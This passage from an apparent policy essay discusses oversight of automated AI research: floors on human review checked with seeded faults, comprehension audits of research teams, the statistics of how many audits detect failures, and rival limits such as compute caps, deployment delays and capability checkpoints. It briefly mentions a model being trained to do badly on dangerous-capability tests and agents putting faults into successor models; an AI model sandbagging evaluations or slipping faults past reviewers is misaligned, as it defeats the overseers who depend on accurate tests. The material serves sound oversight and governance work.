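| Routine tools | Meaningful review of a random 10%, with automated checks on the rest | The company reports the shortfall and reviews a larger sample |

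The percentages are illustrative, but their order reflects how hard a fault is to undo and how many other checks depend on the work. Safeguards have the highest floor because a broken monitor can hide faults everywhere else.

Setting a separate floor for each kind of work leaves less data for each one. A company might change its safeguards only 40 times in a quarter, and its reviewers would soon notice if testers added 50 faulty changes. For small categories, outsiders could instead question the people responsible for the work.

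### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues have worked out such a procedure in detail. If a team fails a comprehension audit, the oral examination described earlier, the company must stop relying on the research the audit covered.

Outside auditors would first learn how the company works, then follow its research through code records, experiments and upcoming approvals. They would have a fixed number of audits and choose most of them freely. They might pick research that is important or new, that comes from a team nobody has audited lately, or where people seem to have hardly looked at the agents' work. They would choose the rest at random so that results are comparable over time.

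The auditors study the code, results and decision records before the team knows about the audit. If they find good evidence that the team understands the work, or that the risk is low, they can write a short screening report instead of holding a meeting, unless they selected the work at random. If there is a meeting, the company proposes who will attend, and the auditors can insist on anyone who played a material part in the work. The meeting takes place soon afterwards, to prevent cramming.

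Someone on the team must show, without help from AI, a thorough understanding of each important aspect of the design, code and research process. Good familiarity is enough for the findings and their analysis. The auditors repeat answers back to check their own understanding, and allow for nerves, disabilities and limited fluency.

| Result | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone can answer adequately on every important aspect | None, though the auditors may suggest improvements |
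| Conditional pass | A gap in a less important part, or one left by a departing expert | A manager must close the gap by a deadline, and the auditors check |
| Failure | One critical gap, or poor understanding throughout an important part | The work stops, along with any release or internal use of systems that depend on it, until the auditors confirm a remedy |
| Unable to assess | The meeting didn't take place in time | The same restrictions as a failure, until it does |

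A team would lose its authority to release anything after repeated failures or failures in critical systems. The company would also have to withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. If the failures were widespread, it would have to revise its safety policy.

In the running example, an auditor might ask how the new training recipe keeps test questions out of the data. The team replies that a filter removes them. The auditor asks what the filter does with a reworded question, and nobody knows. That could be a critical gap, in which case the team would fail. A team that knew about the weakness and could explain why they accepted it for a small experiment might pass. Bodkin and colleagues don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of understanding, so a team can pass an audit after making a bad decision, and someone else still has to review that decision.

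Team members see a draft report and can ask for corrections. If they or their managers still disagree, they can appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team could study before a second meeting. It can also order a new audit by different people. Restrictions stay in force during the appeal. This prevents a company from appealing just to get a release out, but a wrongly failed team loses time.

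Bodkin and colleagues say audit results must not affect anyone's performance review, so that staff will admit what they don't know. This rule may be hard to maintain when one person's answer delays a release that hundreds of colleagues are waiting for. Outside auditors may also hesitate to fail a company that pays them or gives them access voluntarily. Bodkin and colleagues' strongest remedy is to make audits mandatory and not let the company choose its auditor.

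### How many audits are enough?

The number of audits needed to discover a problem depends on how common the problem is. Let *f* be the share of research that would fail an audit. If auditors choose at random and failures are independent, each audit has a chance of 1 − *f* of finding nothing wrong, and *n* audits in a row have a chance of (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance *p* of finding at least one failure is therefore

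*p* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*)

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, it takes 17 audits to have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) = 16.01, rounded up). If only 5% would fail, it takes 90.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
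| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

**A single failed audit shows that failures happen but reveals little about how common they are.** If one audit in 17 fails, the estimated failure rate is 6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to 29%. If none of the 17 fails, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 16%.

A single failure is a good reason to stop the research that failed and inspect the team more closely, but a poor reason to halt the whole company. A company where only 5% of the work would fail still has a 58% chance of at least one failure in 17 audits. A broader halt could require at least four failures in those audits. A company with a 5% failure rate would have less than a 1% chance of reaching four, while one with a 25% rate would have a 65% chance.

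The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they miss half, a failure rate of 25% looks like 12.5%, and they need 35 audits instead of 17. Failures are probably not independent either, because one overstretched team may produce many of them. Auditors can find rare problems sooner by following warning signs, but they should leave those audits out of any estimate of the overall rate.

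Bodkin and colleagues propose piloting this untested method with 22 audits that have no binding consequences. If 10% of the work would fail an audit, that number gives a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. The pilot would take two auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours, and the company's staff about 150 hours, not counting the time to train the auditors and set up their access. One goal is for two auditors grading separately to agree at least 90% of the time. If the pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy.

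### Rival limits

Most limits proposed in 2026 would slow AI research directly instead of requiring people to check it. In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added principles for legislation in November.

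One option is a capability checkpoint, a level of ability at which a company would have to stop training or using a model until safety and security had caught up. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) suggests that developers respond together when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Outsiders can run such tests if they have access to unreleased models, though a company might train a model to do badly on the tests. Even a model below the checkpoint can put a serious fault into its successor.

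A cap on research computing power is easier to verify. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that companies might have to use 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving only 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so they would gain little by disguising other work as safety. Auditors inside each company would check how it used its machines. They would also have to make sure that it didn't train on its customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside.

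*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic also counts computing power among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. But a cap on computing power restricts careful and careless research equally. A company could stay within its 5% cap while its agents did all of the research and nobody read it.

A third proposal would require companies to wait before using a new model for AI research. The AI Futures Project suggested nine months. Lifland (2026), writing for the same group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait in addition to that delay.

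Lifland's modelling suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait would postpone it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Delaying one training run by six weeks while research continued would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days. These are medians from a highly uncertain model. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the rule covers every small improvement. Amodei's version applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

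| Limit | How easily outsiders could verify it | How close it is to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Capability checkpoint | Fairly easily, with access to unreleased models | Close for dangerous abilities, distant for unchecked research |
| Cap on research computing power | Most easily, from records of how the company uses its machines | Distant, because it limits all research alike |
| Delay before a model does AI research | Less easily, because auditors must decide what counts as AI research and as a new model | Closer, because people have time to find flaws before the model shapes its successors |
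| Floor on human review | With difficulty, through seeded faults, audits and internal records | Close to one harm, serious faults that nobody stops |

A more ambitious option is to limit the risk itself. The AI Futures Project described a rule under which several outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that risk below a level such as 1% a month. This limit would be the most directly tied to the harm, but it would depend entirely on the assessors' judgement. In August the AI Futures Project considered this the best approach if governments could carry it out well, but by December it was arguing against using it for now.

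A delay and a floor on human review would work well together, because a delay alone doesn't ensure that anyone examines the model, and examining it takes time. At the pace of Bodkin and colleagues' pilot, two auditors could complete four audits in 14 days or 17 in 60. If a quarter of the research behind a new model would fail an audit, four audits would have a 68% chance of finding at least one failure, and 17 would have a 99% chance.

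### Researchers' doubts about red lines

Many AI researchers doubt that any fixed limit would work well. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were divided over red lines (limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments), but almost all favoured more transparency.

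One participant, a forecaster, said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it should prevent. A company can measure a benchmark score exactly, but a harmless model might pass the benchmark and a dangerous one might fail it. Other participants worried that a limit would be extremely hard to verify, or that it would come too early and block useful work, or too late to help.

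The interviews are better evidence of what the objections are than of how many researchers hold them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of them found through personal contacts, and 25 agreed to take part. The interviews also took place before AI led much of the research at any company that has published figures.

The objection applies to human review too. As agents improve, they will make different mistakes, and last year's seeded faults may become easy to spot, so an outside body would have to keep replacing the seeded faults. Even if those faults were perfect, a company could meet every floor while its models advanced too fast for society to adapt, because the floor limits unchecked faults, not the speed of progress.

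The drift is smaller for a measure of what reviewers catch than for a benchmark, because a missed fault is itself part of the danger. Concrete rules also leave less room for argument, an advantage one of Field and colleagues' participants recognised when he called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A company can argue for months about whether its risk is acceptable, but whether its reviewers stopped 15 faults or 30 is much harder to dispute.

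### Competitors may not wait

A company that halts its research may fall behind a rival that doesn't. The employees who signed the July letter accepted that no company can realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic gave a similar reason for loosening its commitments. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* (2026), a critic named Giansiracusa put the chance of a slowdown at zero.

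Anthropic's recent delay shows that a leading company will slow down a little on its own, but it doesn't show that others will follow. Amodei hopes they will, because companies compete for staff who care about safety. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, while Lifland wants one as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China.

This objection is strongest against halting limits that one company adopts alone. A law that applied to every US developer would remove most of the disadvantage within the country. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are four to eight months behind and, because they learn so much from American models, would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. If that is right, American companies could halt briefly without losing their lead, but not for long.

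The objection is much weaker against reporting and audits, because a company that could not spare 150 hours of staff time for a pilot would have very little capacity for any safety work.

### Better automated checks

A floor on human review could also force a company to keep a worse safeguard. Suppose an automated check stops 80 of 100 serious faults and human reviewers stop 6 of the remaining 20, for a total of 86. If the company could spend the reviewers' salaries on a better check that stopped 90 by itself, keeping the reviewers to meet the floor would let 4 more faults through.

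The rule could allow for this by letting a company replace human review of routine tools once its automated check had stopped more seeded faults than people and the old check together. Outsiders would have to choose the faults and include some designed to fool AI models. The case for keeping the floor is stronger for training, evaluations and safeguards, because people who no longer review this work may lose the understanding they need to notice that the automated check has failed. Bodkin and colleagues would keep human oversight until someone makes a strong safety case for doing without it.

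### No percentage is known to be safe

Nobody has data showing that an AI company becomes dangerous when its reviewers stop less than any particular share of faults. Records from ordinary software projects don't help much, because the amount of review in those projects did not reliably predict later defects. Fist and colleagues consider the risks of automated AI research plausible but hard to evaluate with existing evidence.

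Other proposed limits have the same weakness. The AI Futures Project offered its limit of 1% a month as an example based on rough guesses, and acknowledged that it is far higher than the US aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. But aviation regulators can learn from many flights and component tests, while nobody can wait for a series of AI catastrophes to find the right limit.

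Until better data exist, a company's research should not be halted merely because a percentage has dropped below some line. A halt should depend on a specific finding, such as a training recipe that nobody reviewed or a safety test that the people who wrote it can't explain. The percentage should still be reported, and a sharp fall should not be ignored.

Companies could start collecting the missing data by comparing their own teams. Suppose two teams do similar work with the same agents, but one team's reviewers stop 60% of seeded faults and the other's stop 20%. If seeded faults are a good guide to real ones, the first team should let through half as many serious faults (40% instead of 80%). If the faults discovered over the next year don't show roughly that difference, the seeded faults are a poor guide, and a minimum catch rate based on them would not provide protection.
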